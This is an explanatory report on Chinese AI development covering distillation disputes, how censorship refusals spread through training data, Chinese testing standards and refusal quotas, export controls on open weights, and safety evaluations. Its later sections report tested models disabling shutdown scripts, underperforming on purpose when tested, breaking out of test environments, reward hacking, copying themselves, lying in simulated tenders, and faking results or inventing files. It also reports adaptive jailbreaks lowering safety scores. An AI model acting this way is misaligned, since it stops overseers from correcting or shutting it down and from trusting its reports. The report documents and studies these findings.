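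Copying text is also a cheap way to acquire another company's preference tuning. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* points out that a developer would otherwise need realistic prompts and human annotators. If the teacher model's annotators favoured long, courteous answers, the student model will learn to write them without being trained on any comparisons. Training also treats any false statements in those answers as correct. GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback had a similar influence, though they passed on its judgements rather than its prose.

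Refusals can pass from one model to another through a few training examples. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 distillation examples, to which they had added some of R1's scripted answers about Taiwan. With 10 scripted answers added, the model censored 82% of new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. With 10 plain refusals instead, it censored 98.5%. The behaviour spread to other sensitive topics, while maths and science scores barely changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the censorship.

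DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train its own distilled models, and those models' low refusal rates suggest that very few of the examples contained political refusals. The choice of examples therefore matters more than the teacher's overall behaviour. According to ASIS International, the White House official Michael Kratsios said in an April 2026 memo that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. This can also happen unintentionally, because a developer who collects only useful answers will have few refusals in the data, and the student will have little chance to learn them.

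*Safety Offset Learning* cites work by Cloud and colleagues in which a teacher model's behavioural traits passed to a student model through data that seemed unrelated to them, which makes this kind of influence harder to filter out. In their experiments, the effect depended on the two models sharing a base model, so it is more of a concern when a Qwen model is trained on another Qwen model's outputs than when it is trained on Claude's.

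### The dispute over distillation

American companies had complained about Chinese distillation well before the US government issued a formal warning. According to Just Security, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models and had disguised their access. In February 2026, according to Fudan University, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

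In September the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says the Chinese government probably knew. It also describes a grey market of go-between services, called "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to the scale, the evasion of access limits and the breach of the US developers' terms.

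The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and that Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 to make its models better at software engineering and customer service. MiniMax allegedly tried to convince Anthropic's coding tool that it was a MiniMax product.

Parts of the advisory seem inconsistent with the models' release dates. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled a list of models to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Neither could have contributed to the R1 of January 2025, though they could have contributed to later versions of V3. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use. These problems don't show that the central allegation is wrong, but they are a reason not to rely on the lists for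 the history of a particular model.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears", according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). Distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the charge that the companies obtained the outputs by evading restrictions.

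Independent evidence supports the claim that the practice is widespread. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. It also notes that distillation is not illegal.

### How much of China's progress it explains

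The advisory calls distillation the core of the six companies' strategy. People closer to the technology tend to consider it less important. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that frontier models' outputs give a new model a quick start in reasoning, but that Chinese labs would not slow down much without them. Interconnected's *why do some chinese ai labs distill* predicts that losing access to these outputs would hurt independent labs most, since companies like Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of their own data.

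Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, according to Just Security. That lag is consistent with Chinese labs copying each new American model, but also with them doing similar research with fewer chips.

In the control run for the Taiwan test, just 1,000 distillation examples raised the Qwen model's score on a 500-problem maths test from 77.0% to 84.6%, and on a hard science test from 33.8% to 41.9%. Its score on AIME 2024, a harder maths competition, stayed at 16.7%. R1-Zero improved greatly on AIME 2024 by learning from its own attempts, although its base model could have learned from other models' text during pre-training.

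Distillation probably saves the most effort on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Most of the skills on the agencies' list for DeepSeek are hard to check, including legal work, creative writing and coaching, though the Moonshot list also includes maths and software engineering, where checking is easier. But distillation can't account for the training algorithms GRPO, GSPO or CISPO, which American developers have taken from Chinese papers.

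### From Chinese models to foreign ones

DeepSeek's distilled models brought R1's way of reasoning to two other model families, Qwen and Llama. By May 2026, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had 24.7 million downloads, almost exactly as many as R1, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama version had 4.6 million. The distilled models are much smaller than R1, so far more people can run them. Most of those users get DeepSeek's step-by-step reasoning with hardly any of its political refusals.

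Foreign labs also train their models on the outputs of Chinese models. The American lab Thinking Machines pre-trained its Inkling model independently but began fine-tuning it with data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. The Allen Institute's OLMo 3 drew on OpenThoughts, a collection of reasoning examples whose third version contains solutions generated by Alibaba's QwQ-32B. These cases give some support to what China's commerce ministry said about American companies. Sequoia, which invests in AI companies, attributes the practice partly to licensing, since Kimi's terms allow its outputs to be used this way, while OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit such use of theirs.

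Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt shows how difficult it is to trace the effects of training data generated with Chinese models. The company's documentation lists post-training data that it generated this way. When Ko asked in simplified characters whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, Bolt gave "yes" a probability of 0.91. The probability was 0.06 when the question was in traditional characters and 0.03 when it was in English.

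Ordinary web text explains the bias more convincingly than Chinese teacher models, which are another possible cause. Ko examined 740,000 Chinese web documents and found that passages about Taiwan in simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as those in traditional characters. A bias inherited mainly from a teacher model would not depend so obviously on the script. Nvidia had also tested for bias only in English, where Bolt's answers leaned towards Taipei.

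Tracing a model's behaviour to its source will get harder as models learn from models that learned from others. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, expects more developers to use open models as teachers and notes that this makes it difficult to say whose outputs a new model learned from. Using open models as teachers could also spread deliberate errors. The US agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect large-scale distillation. If a Chinese lab trained an open model on those answers and an American lab then used that model as a teacher, some of the errors could end up in American models.

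## What Chinese law and standards ask developers to train for

DeepSeek-R1 still refused questions about Chinese politics when people ran it on their own machines, so DeepSeek must have trained at least some of these refusals into the weights. Chinese law gives developers a reason to do this, because it holds a company that offers a chatbot to the public in China responsible for what the chatbot writes. The official test penalizes both forbidden answers and needless refusals.

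### The Interim Measures of 2023

The Interim Measures for generative AI services, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies, took effect in August 2023. The law firm Han Kun (2023) explains that they apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Research and internal use are exempt. The rules bind whoever runs the service, whether people reach it through an app or a programming interface (API).

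The most detailed duties concern content. The Measures (available in English as Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*) require providers to uphold "socialist core values". Their services must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image, promotes separatism, terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads false and harmful information. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report it to the authorities.

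The duty on accuracy is weaker. The CAC's April 2023 draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model developer could guarantee. The final text only requires providers to take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable, so a company can comply even if its model still hallucinates.

Providers must also use training data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and get consent to use personal information. They must take steps to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. When people label data, the provider must set clear labelling rules, train the annotators and spot-check their work. These requirements would cover the human comparisons used in RLHF and DPO, although neither method appears in the Measures.

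No article deals specifically with open weights. A lab that uploads a model to Hugging Face without offering it as a service in China seems to fall under the exemption for organisations that develop generative AI but don't provide it to the Chinese public. If another company downloads the model and builds a public chatbot in China, that company takes on the duties, even though it had no say in the original training. Most large Chinese labs both run a chatbot and publish weights. Training a separate version for download would cost extra, so the published model is likely to include whatever training the lab did for the regulated service.

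### Who writes the rules and who tests the models

| Body | Role | Legal force of its documents |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Internet regulator; receives filings for public AI services | The Interim Measures are binding |
| TC260 | National cybersecurity standards committee; writes tests and guidance | Recommended standards, which support the filings; non-binding frameworks |
| CAICT | Government-affiliated research institute; tests models and publishes reports | None |
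| AI Industry Alliance | Industry association whose secretariat is at CAICT; collects companies' safety commitments | None |

Article 17 of the Measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. It doesn't explain how to do the assessment, but TC260 did so in early 2024 in a technical document called TC260-003. SESEC, a project that posts a European standards expert to China, describes TC260-003 as a supporting document for the Measures.

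CAICT publishes its own evaluations, including tests of hallucination, and advises companies, but it has no such role in the filing process. In its January 2026 report, CAICT argues that companies urgently need a systematic framework for action because evaluation is getting harder and traditional management methods no longer fit.

In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed the AI Industry Alliance's safety commitments, which go beyond the law. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models before release to find weaknesses, protect their data and infrastructure, disclose what their models can and can't do, and research the risks of the most advanced systems. A later text adds a promise to take part in international exchanges on risk assessment. A company that breaks these promises faces no legal penalty, and the commitments set no pass rates that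 an outsider could check.

### The testing standard

In April 2025 the government turned TC260-003 into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect that November. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The "T" in "GB/T" means the standard is recommended, not mandatory, but its introduction describes it as supporting filing, registration and testing, so a company that ignores it takes a risk. CSET's translators are unsure how far officials can enforce the stricter parts, given how quickly Chinese companies release new models.

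The organisations that drafted the standard include the developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax, Baidu, Huawei and 01.AI, as well as Peking, Tsinghua and Fudan universities. Standards work gives rival labs another way to agree on what a model should refuse, even if they never exchange data.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Each provider builds its own bank of test questions, with a minimum number for every risk.

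| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, obscenity | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or occupation | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
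| Failings in specialised services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers | 20 |

The list does not explicitly include help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, or models deceiving their users. The first group includes a catch-all for other illegal content, but a provider could build a complete question bank without testing for any of these three risks.

Providers need three banks, and have to update them at least once a month.

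| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Passing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of content | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

TC260 had already set these pass rates in its 2024 document, TC260-003, which AGORA published in English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. That document also required providers who build derivative models from another company's foundation model to use one filed with the authorities. The model-safety chapter of the 2025 standard omits this rule.

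The test puts little pressure on developers to reduce hallucination. Inaccuracy and uselessness count as risks mainly in fields such as medicine, psychological counselling and finance. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a provider needs only 20 on each of these two risks, 40 in total. If the test sample has the same proportions, a model that failed every such question would lose two percentage points, and it can lose ten and still pass. The standard also requires "technical measures" to reduce errors, but it sets no maximum error rate, and the assessor only checks that the measures exist.

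### The balance of refusals

Suppose a model estimates how risky each question is and refuses when the estimate is above a cut-off. Its developer tries three cut-offs on 300 questions sampled from each refusal bank. To pass, the model must refuse at least 285 of the questions it should refuse and no more than 15 of those it should answer.

| Version | Refused, of 300 it should refuse | Refused, of 300 it should answer | Result |
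|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 297 (99%) | 36 (12%) | Fail |
| Middle | 288 (96%) | 12 (4%) | Pass |
| Permissive | 270 (90%) | 3 (1%) | Fail |

The cautious version refuses more dangerous questions than the middle one, but it fails because it also refuses too many harmless ones. Without the second question bank, the best strategy would be to refuse everything. A model that did so would also do very well on the content test, because a refusal contains almost none of the 31 risks.

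A developer also needs some margin because the samples are small. A model whose true refusal rates are exactly 95% and 5% has about a 57% chance of passing each test and about a one-in-three chance of passing both. With true rates of 97% and 3%, it has about a 96% chance of passing both.

The questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, so a model can't pass by refusing everything that sounds political. But the refusal test only measures whether the model answers, not whether the answer is complete or true. The easiest way to pass both this test and the content test is to teach the model an approved answer. R1's behaviour fits that incentive, since nearly all the evasions that Naseh and colleagues collected were stock answers, not outright refusals. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained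 R1 for the test, because the company may have had other reasons to avoid offending officials.

### Training or filters

The standard makes it hard for a company to rely on separate software that blocks bad questions and answers instead of changing the model. CSET's translation defines "model-generated content" as the model's direct output, before any other processing, and the 90% pass rate applies to that content. A filter that deletes bad answers afterwards shouldn't help a provider reach that rate.

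The standard gives two examples of how to make the model itself safer. One is to optimise the model on the bank of test questions and then test it again. The other is safety fine-tuning on examples labelled for the purpose. For problems that come up after launch, it lists instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model trained on the test questions may learn those questions without becoming safer in general. Monthly updates to the bank reduce this problem but don't remove it, because the same provider writes the new questions.

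Providers must also filter what users type, using keywords, classifiers or other means. Their keyword library must contain at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly. They must suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal content. If a service runs on a phone or another device, the provider must also check output on the device and send it updated keywords whenever it is online.

Companies therefore have to use both training and filtering, but nobody has published a study of how much each company relies on one or the other. DeepSeek's R1 is the clearest case of training, because its refusals persist in the downloaded model and DeepSeek has described the safety reward model it used. When researchers have tested a model only through a company's online service, they can't tell a trained refusal from a filtered one.

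The rules on labelling affect preference tuning too. Providers must write separate instructions for labelling capability and safety data, a division similar to that in Peking University's Safe RLHF. They can spot-check capability labels in batches, but a person has to approve every safety label. A dataset such as COIG-P, which relies on models' judgements, wouldn't meet that requirement if a provider used it for safety training.

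A provider can't use a data source, including an open dataset, if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". It must also combine foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data, though the standard doesn't give a ratio. A lab can still use an American preference dataset, but must first screen it against Chinese content rules.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 covers the larger risks missing from the test in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has revised every September since 2024. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee wrote the latest version with research institutes and companies, under the CAC's guidance.

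| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models | Encourages open-source sharing; warns that flaws pass to models built on a flawed one | More concern about deliberate abuse | Warns that users can remove safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy |
| Alignment | Deals with poor training data and labelling | Gives technical advice for each stage of a system's life | Names insufficient alignment as a cause of unreliable safeguards |
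| Loss of control | A possible future risk | A governing principle | The same principle, with examples from recent tests |
| Legally binding | No | No | No |

The first version of the framework treated loss of control as a distant possibility (SESEC, *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*, 2024, TC260's own translation). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes it as an extreme scenario in which AI becomes self-aware and escapes human control, listed alongside job losses and data centres' electricity use.

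A year later, TC260 added preventing loss of control to the principles at the front of the document. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in an official commentary, according to China Daily. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also highlights the growing concern about losing control of AI and about the abuse of open-source models. In a report covered by *AI Safety in China #24*, however, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the risk unlikely in the near term.

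TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that disabled shutdown scripts so that they could finish a task, models that performed worse on purpose after noticing a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. It lists hiding abilities, deceiving evaluators and refusing users' instructions as safety risks of the model itself, alongside hallucination.

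Version 3.0 is also more specific about how safety training fails. If alignment is insufficient, a model doesn't properly absorb the safety rules, and its safeguards become unreliable. TC260 criticizes both closed and open models. The maker of a closed model designs the safeguards alone, so outsiders have trouble auditing them and users can't adjust them. Users of an open model can weaken or remove its safeguards, and the maker can't send a fix to every copy. The criticism of open models matches the evidence from altered Qwen models, but TC260 doesn't conclude that labs should stop publishing weights.

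The framework also warns labs about training on other models' outputs. If synthetic data isn't carefully filtered, errors and existing biases can build up from one round of training to the next, and rarer information can disappear.

None of this creates a legal duty. Haynes Boone's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* calls the first version non-binding. In a television interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that the framework isn't mandatory, but that regulators can use it to judge companies. Some of its contents may therefore affect companies before they become law. The presenter said that version 3.0 draws red lines for downloading and using open models, and asked how to balance safety with development. Wen answered that safety requirements should be stricter where risk is higher and looser where it is lower. Chinese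 developers don't yet have to show that an agent won't disable a shutdown script, although they do have to show that a chatbot won't incite separatism.

### Export controls and open weights

On July 17, 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open ...", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads the speech as showing that the government wants both openness and control and hasn't settled the balance. Xi's next point was about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended by calling for better safeguards against loss of control. The phrase he used for openness also dates back to a 2017 government plan, from before large language models existed. Webster's reading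 is more convincing than that of some observers, who took the one line as a decision in favour of open weights.

On October 16, in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The prohibited ones include software that uses AI to write and mutate malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists as prohibited the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities would be restricted, so exporting them would require a licence.

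How the draft treats a model depends on how it reaches people abroad. A ministry spokesperson explained the differences to Xinhua.

| Route abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Technology already public through open-source release or papers | Not covered |
| New open-source release of AI technology | Automatic licence or similar easy procedure |
| Use through an API, app, website or online software | Not covered |
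| Lightweight version running on a user's device | Not covered |
| Restricted model installed on servers abroad | Covered |
| Restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad | Covered, but may get an automatic licence |

Open release thus gets easier treatment than many private deals. A company may need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model for one foreign customer, but it gets a nearly automatic one if it publishes the model for everyone. This suggests that the ministries want to keep track of technology transfers without damaging the open ecosystem, more than they want to keep capable models inside China. The easy procedure probably doesn't extend to prohibited technologies, since Chinese law has no licence for exporting those.

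The public could comment on the draft until November 15, but a registration rule applied at once. Until the revised list takes effect, companies must register before transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad or licensing it for use there. On October 22, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, as ChinaTechNews reports in *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Both companies' models were already used worldwide, so the immediate effect was additional paperwork.

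### Whether Beijing will limit open release

People who expect limits can point to months of official discussion. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes how the commerce ministry has led closed-door talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu since June 2026 about foreign access to the most advanced models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, believe officials are moving towards a tiered system. They describe a proposal that Chen Bing of Nankai University made at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May. Basic models would need only a filing. Frontier models would face a security assessment and real export controls, and companies would not normally publish technology vital to national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, such as those that could help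 make biological or chemical weapons.

Cheung and Wang also explain why Beijing has supported openness so far. Chinese labs have much less computing power than American ones. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had 5% of the American total. Publishing weights lets outside developers improve the models and lets Chinese chipmakers tune their products for them. It also lets government offices, banks and the military run a model offline on confidential data, without a supplier being able to cut them off. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most people couldn't afford the hardware to misuse the largest models on a scale that threatens China, and that the United States already has stronger models.

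That last argument is weaker than the others. A criminal group might need a large model for only a few days and could rent the hardware. The argument also stops holding once smaller models catch up.

Webster doubts that fear of dissent will lead to a ban, because the state already monitors how people in China get online and communicate. A serious cyberattack or a demonstration that a model can help design a pathogen would be more likely to change officials' minds. Even then, they could still allow publication but order labs to remove dangerous material from the training data or train in stronger refusals. Officials may also think they can safely wait. If the best Chinese models are about six months behind the American ones, American companies should encounter a new danger first.

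Both responses have a flaw. If officials rely on stronger refusals, users can strip them out of an open model, as TC260 itself acknowledges. Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data would last longer, though someone could try to restore that knowledge through fine-tuning. A six-month warning is useful only for models that aren't yet public. By the time an American lab discovers a danger, a Chinese model with some of the same ability may already be on thousands of computers.

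The October draft makes a general ban look unlikely in the near future. The title of Concordia AI's October 29 *AI Safety in China* briefing likewise calls the controls "not the end of open weight". The draft partly resembles Chen's tiers, with a short list of prohibitions at the top, but frontier models would get a nearly automatic licence instead of a security assessment. If officials later decide that a model is too dangerous to publish, they could make that licence harder to get without building a new system.

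## What the labs disclose about safety, and what tests find

Chinese companies have to test a chatbot before they offer it to the public in China, but they don't have to publish the results, and they seldom do. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Only 31 of the models, or 3.6%, had a published safety result, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

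### What the count includes

SemiAnalysis counted only results it could match to a specific model. The two middle rows of this table come from subtracting the firm's published figures.

| Disclosure | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result for that model by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Result for that model, but only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no matched result | 13 | 1.5% |
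| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The nine results available by launch matter most for open-weight models, because a company can't recall weights that people downloaded before it published a warning.

The count treats every release alike. The nine companies average 95 releases each, so many of these must be smaller sizes, updates and specialised versions rather than flagship models. A company that publishes one model in ten sizes and reports safety results only for the largest has disclosed results for 10% of its releases but for all of its model families. Alibaba, which publishes models in many sizes, would look worse than a company with a single main line, even if both tested their best model equally well.

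Small models may still be worth counting separately, because they get many of the downloads and a flagship's results may not apply to them. A developer may have trained the small version by distillation, with few refusals in the data. Counting by family would make the companies look better but would hide this gap.

The figures cover only Chinese companies, so they don't show whether Western labs disclose more. A fair comparison would have to apply the same rules to every small model that Google, Meta and Microsoft have published.

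Companies may also have run tests without publishing them, as China Economic Review points out. They almost certainly did for public chatbots. CAICT's July 2025 test of coding models, whose results are also largely anonymous, covered two models from DeepSeek, nine of Alibaba's Qwen models and four of Zhipu's GLM models. ChinAI reports that CAICT rated one model "controllable risk", three low risk and nine medium risk, which leaves two that must have been rated worse. Only four models did better than medium, so at least five of the nine Qwen models must have been medium risk or worse, but someone choosing a Qwen model can't find out which ones.

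Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. A company that tests a model to satisfy a regulator has little reason to show anyone else the results. Several people told Asia Society that US chip restrictions also leave labs with less computing power for testing, which may limit how much they test but doesn't explain why they keep the results private.

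### Two fuller disclosures

DeepSeek published detailed safety tests of R1 with the *Nature* version of its paper, about eight months after releasing the model. The tests covered 50 languages and included six public benchmarks, DeepSeek's own questions, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

DeepSeek tested R1 both alone and with the filter used in its own service. The filter checks conversations against a list of keywords, then has DeepSeek-V3 judge any that match. DeepSeek concluded that R1 alone was moderately safe, at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and that the filter made it considerably safer. Jailbreaks were a much bigger problem without the filter, and DeepSeek advised anyone building a service on the open model to add something similar.

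DeepSeek still leaves out information that would help outsiders interpret such tests. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's CRFM, a centre that studies large AI models, links to the *Nature* supplement and a disclosure page on DeepSeek's website. It finds that DeepSeek explains how it acquired V3's training data, but not which parts it collected from the web itself and which came from existing public datasets. This makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the benchmark questions were in the training data for R1's base model.

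Alibaba's safety report of April 2025, written with a government standards institute, mainly describes methods. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, Alibaba trains its models for safety with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, using data tailored to Chinese regulations and culture. Annotators follow detailed rulebooks, and the company logs their work so it can trace labels later. Like Baichuan before it, Alibaba uses DPO for safety as well as helpfulness.

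Before release, Alibaba's staff attack the model to find weaknesses. They have a platform, Moyu, that simulates real deployments, and a program called RedChain that generates attacks in several languages and over several turns of conversation. RedChain builds on LangChain, an open-source American toolkit.

Many of the other safeguards belong to Alibaba's online services. A service can answer common questions from a library of pre-approved replies. If the library has no answer, filters check both the question and the model's reply. Alibaba says it improved on Meta's Prompt Guard filter by blocking fewer harmless requests. Alibaba also uses Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, in which a model judges answers against written principles.

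AI Safety in China cites this as evidence that Chinese and Western companies use similar safety techniques and that open-source tools help spread them. Their aims differ more than their techniques. Alibaba mostly describes compliance with Chinese rules and doesn't discuss catastrophic risks. It suggests that licences for open models may need stricter limits on use than ordinary open-source software licences, but later that month it released Qwen3 under a permissive licence.

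### Independent tests of DeepSeek's models

In November 2026, Concordia AI published a much broader test of a single model, the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned it, but the two agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI compared the model with its April predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It ran the tests through an API, with and without guardrails such as filters added outside the model.

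The assessment covered five areas in which advanced AI could cause serious harm.

| Area | Finding for V4 Pro 0813 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Can help people find and exploit software flaws, but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target alone |
| Biological risks | Beats human baselines on some tests and may make certain laboratory tasks easier |
| Chemical risks | Knows a lot of chemistry, but isn't the strongest model tested |
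| Harmful manipulation | Its covert attempts are easier to spot than its predecessor's; avoids harmful persuasion more often than before, but less than other models |
| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long, but often interferes with being shut down |

V4 Pro was less capable of causing harm than the best open and closed models in all five areas. However, in tests without guardrails, it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases to avoid being shut down. With guardrails, it did so in 12%. A model with little ability to escape human control can therefore still resist it.

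Concordia AI also tested jailbreaks that adapt to the model's responses. These lowered safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved the model's resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. That gain is smaller than the largest drop, so in at least one area the guardrails apparently didn't recover all the lost points.

Some of the model's behaviour in the tests resembled the reward hacking that developers see in training. It tended to search directly for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, although it found few exact shortcuts. Tests measure a model's abilities less reliably if it looks up the answers.

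A company that pays for an assessment can still choose which model to submit and when. V4 Pro 0813 appears from its version number to date from August 13, so people could have been using it for about three months before the assessment was published. But several of the findings reflect badly on the company, and a group with no funding from DeepSeek found similar behaviour in another DeepSeek model.

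That group was Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the group ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October, using only the public API. The model was safer than earlier V4 systems in several of them, including a scenario about blackmail. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. In a separate long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite being told not to interfere.

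When Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow shutdown, the rate at which it resisted fell from 39% to 2%. Fangcun attributes the resistance to a drive to finish the task, which fits how developers train agents. If reinforcement learning rewards only completed tasks, an agent that lets itself be shut down before finishing gets no reward. It is encouraging that such a simple instruction works, but whoever deploys the model has to know to include it.

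The two shutdown figures, 40% and 39%, come from different models and tests, so their closeness may be a coincidence. Still, the behaviour appeared in both tests, which makes it less likely that it was an accident of one.

### Tests across many models

Other Chinese models have misbehaved in experiments. *Chinese-powered AI agents show the same deception as their US rivals* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 200 research documents, which found at least 20 studies and tests in which agents lied, hid failures or got around limits. In one simulated tender for contracts, agents running on Kimi K2 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview made false statements in 88% of rounds, and agents running on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did so in 84%. Agents that learned from earlier rounds lied more, and American models showed a similar result.

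Methods for reducing hallucination might not help here, because an agent in a tender may have the right information and still do better by misstating it. Another study in the review found agents that faked results, and sometimes invented files, instead of reporting that a task had failed.

As of September, Reuters had seen no sign of agents built on Chinese models escaping onto the internet or evading a shutdown. The closest case Stan describes is ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, which reached an outside machine and mined cryptocurrency until security systems stopped it. In a 2025 experiment at Fudan University, a system running a Qwen2.5 model learned that it would be replaced and copied itself to another computer without being told to.

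Concordia AI also runs a monitoring platform that tests models from many developers. In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter but that there had been no progress on loss of control. By August, the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. An index that takes account of dangerous abilities can rise even while safeguards improve, so the two findings are compatible. The platform had also moved to version 2.0 in July, so a change of method may explain part of the increase.

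CAICT's tests now also cover more than forbidden content. In an earlier evaluation of coding models, the institute found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. In February 2026 it released a new version of its safety benchmark, with additions including deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. *AI Safety in China* calls this the most comprehensive overhaul so far. Much of the new material is missing from the national standard that companies use for their filings, so CAICT could find a serious problem in a model that had passed the official test.

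### Safeguards that downloaded weights lack

Z.ai, which announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, said it had added several layers of protection to the model, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). These included systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the downloaded weights, and users can weaken it.

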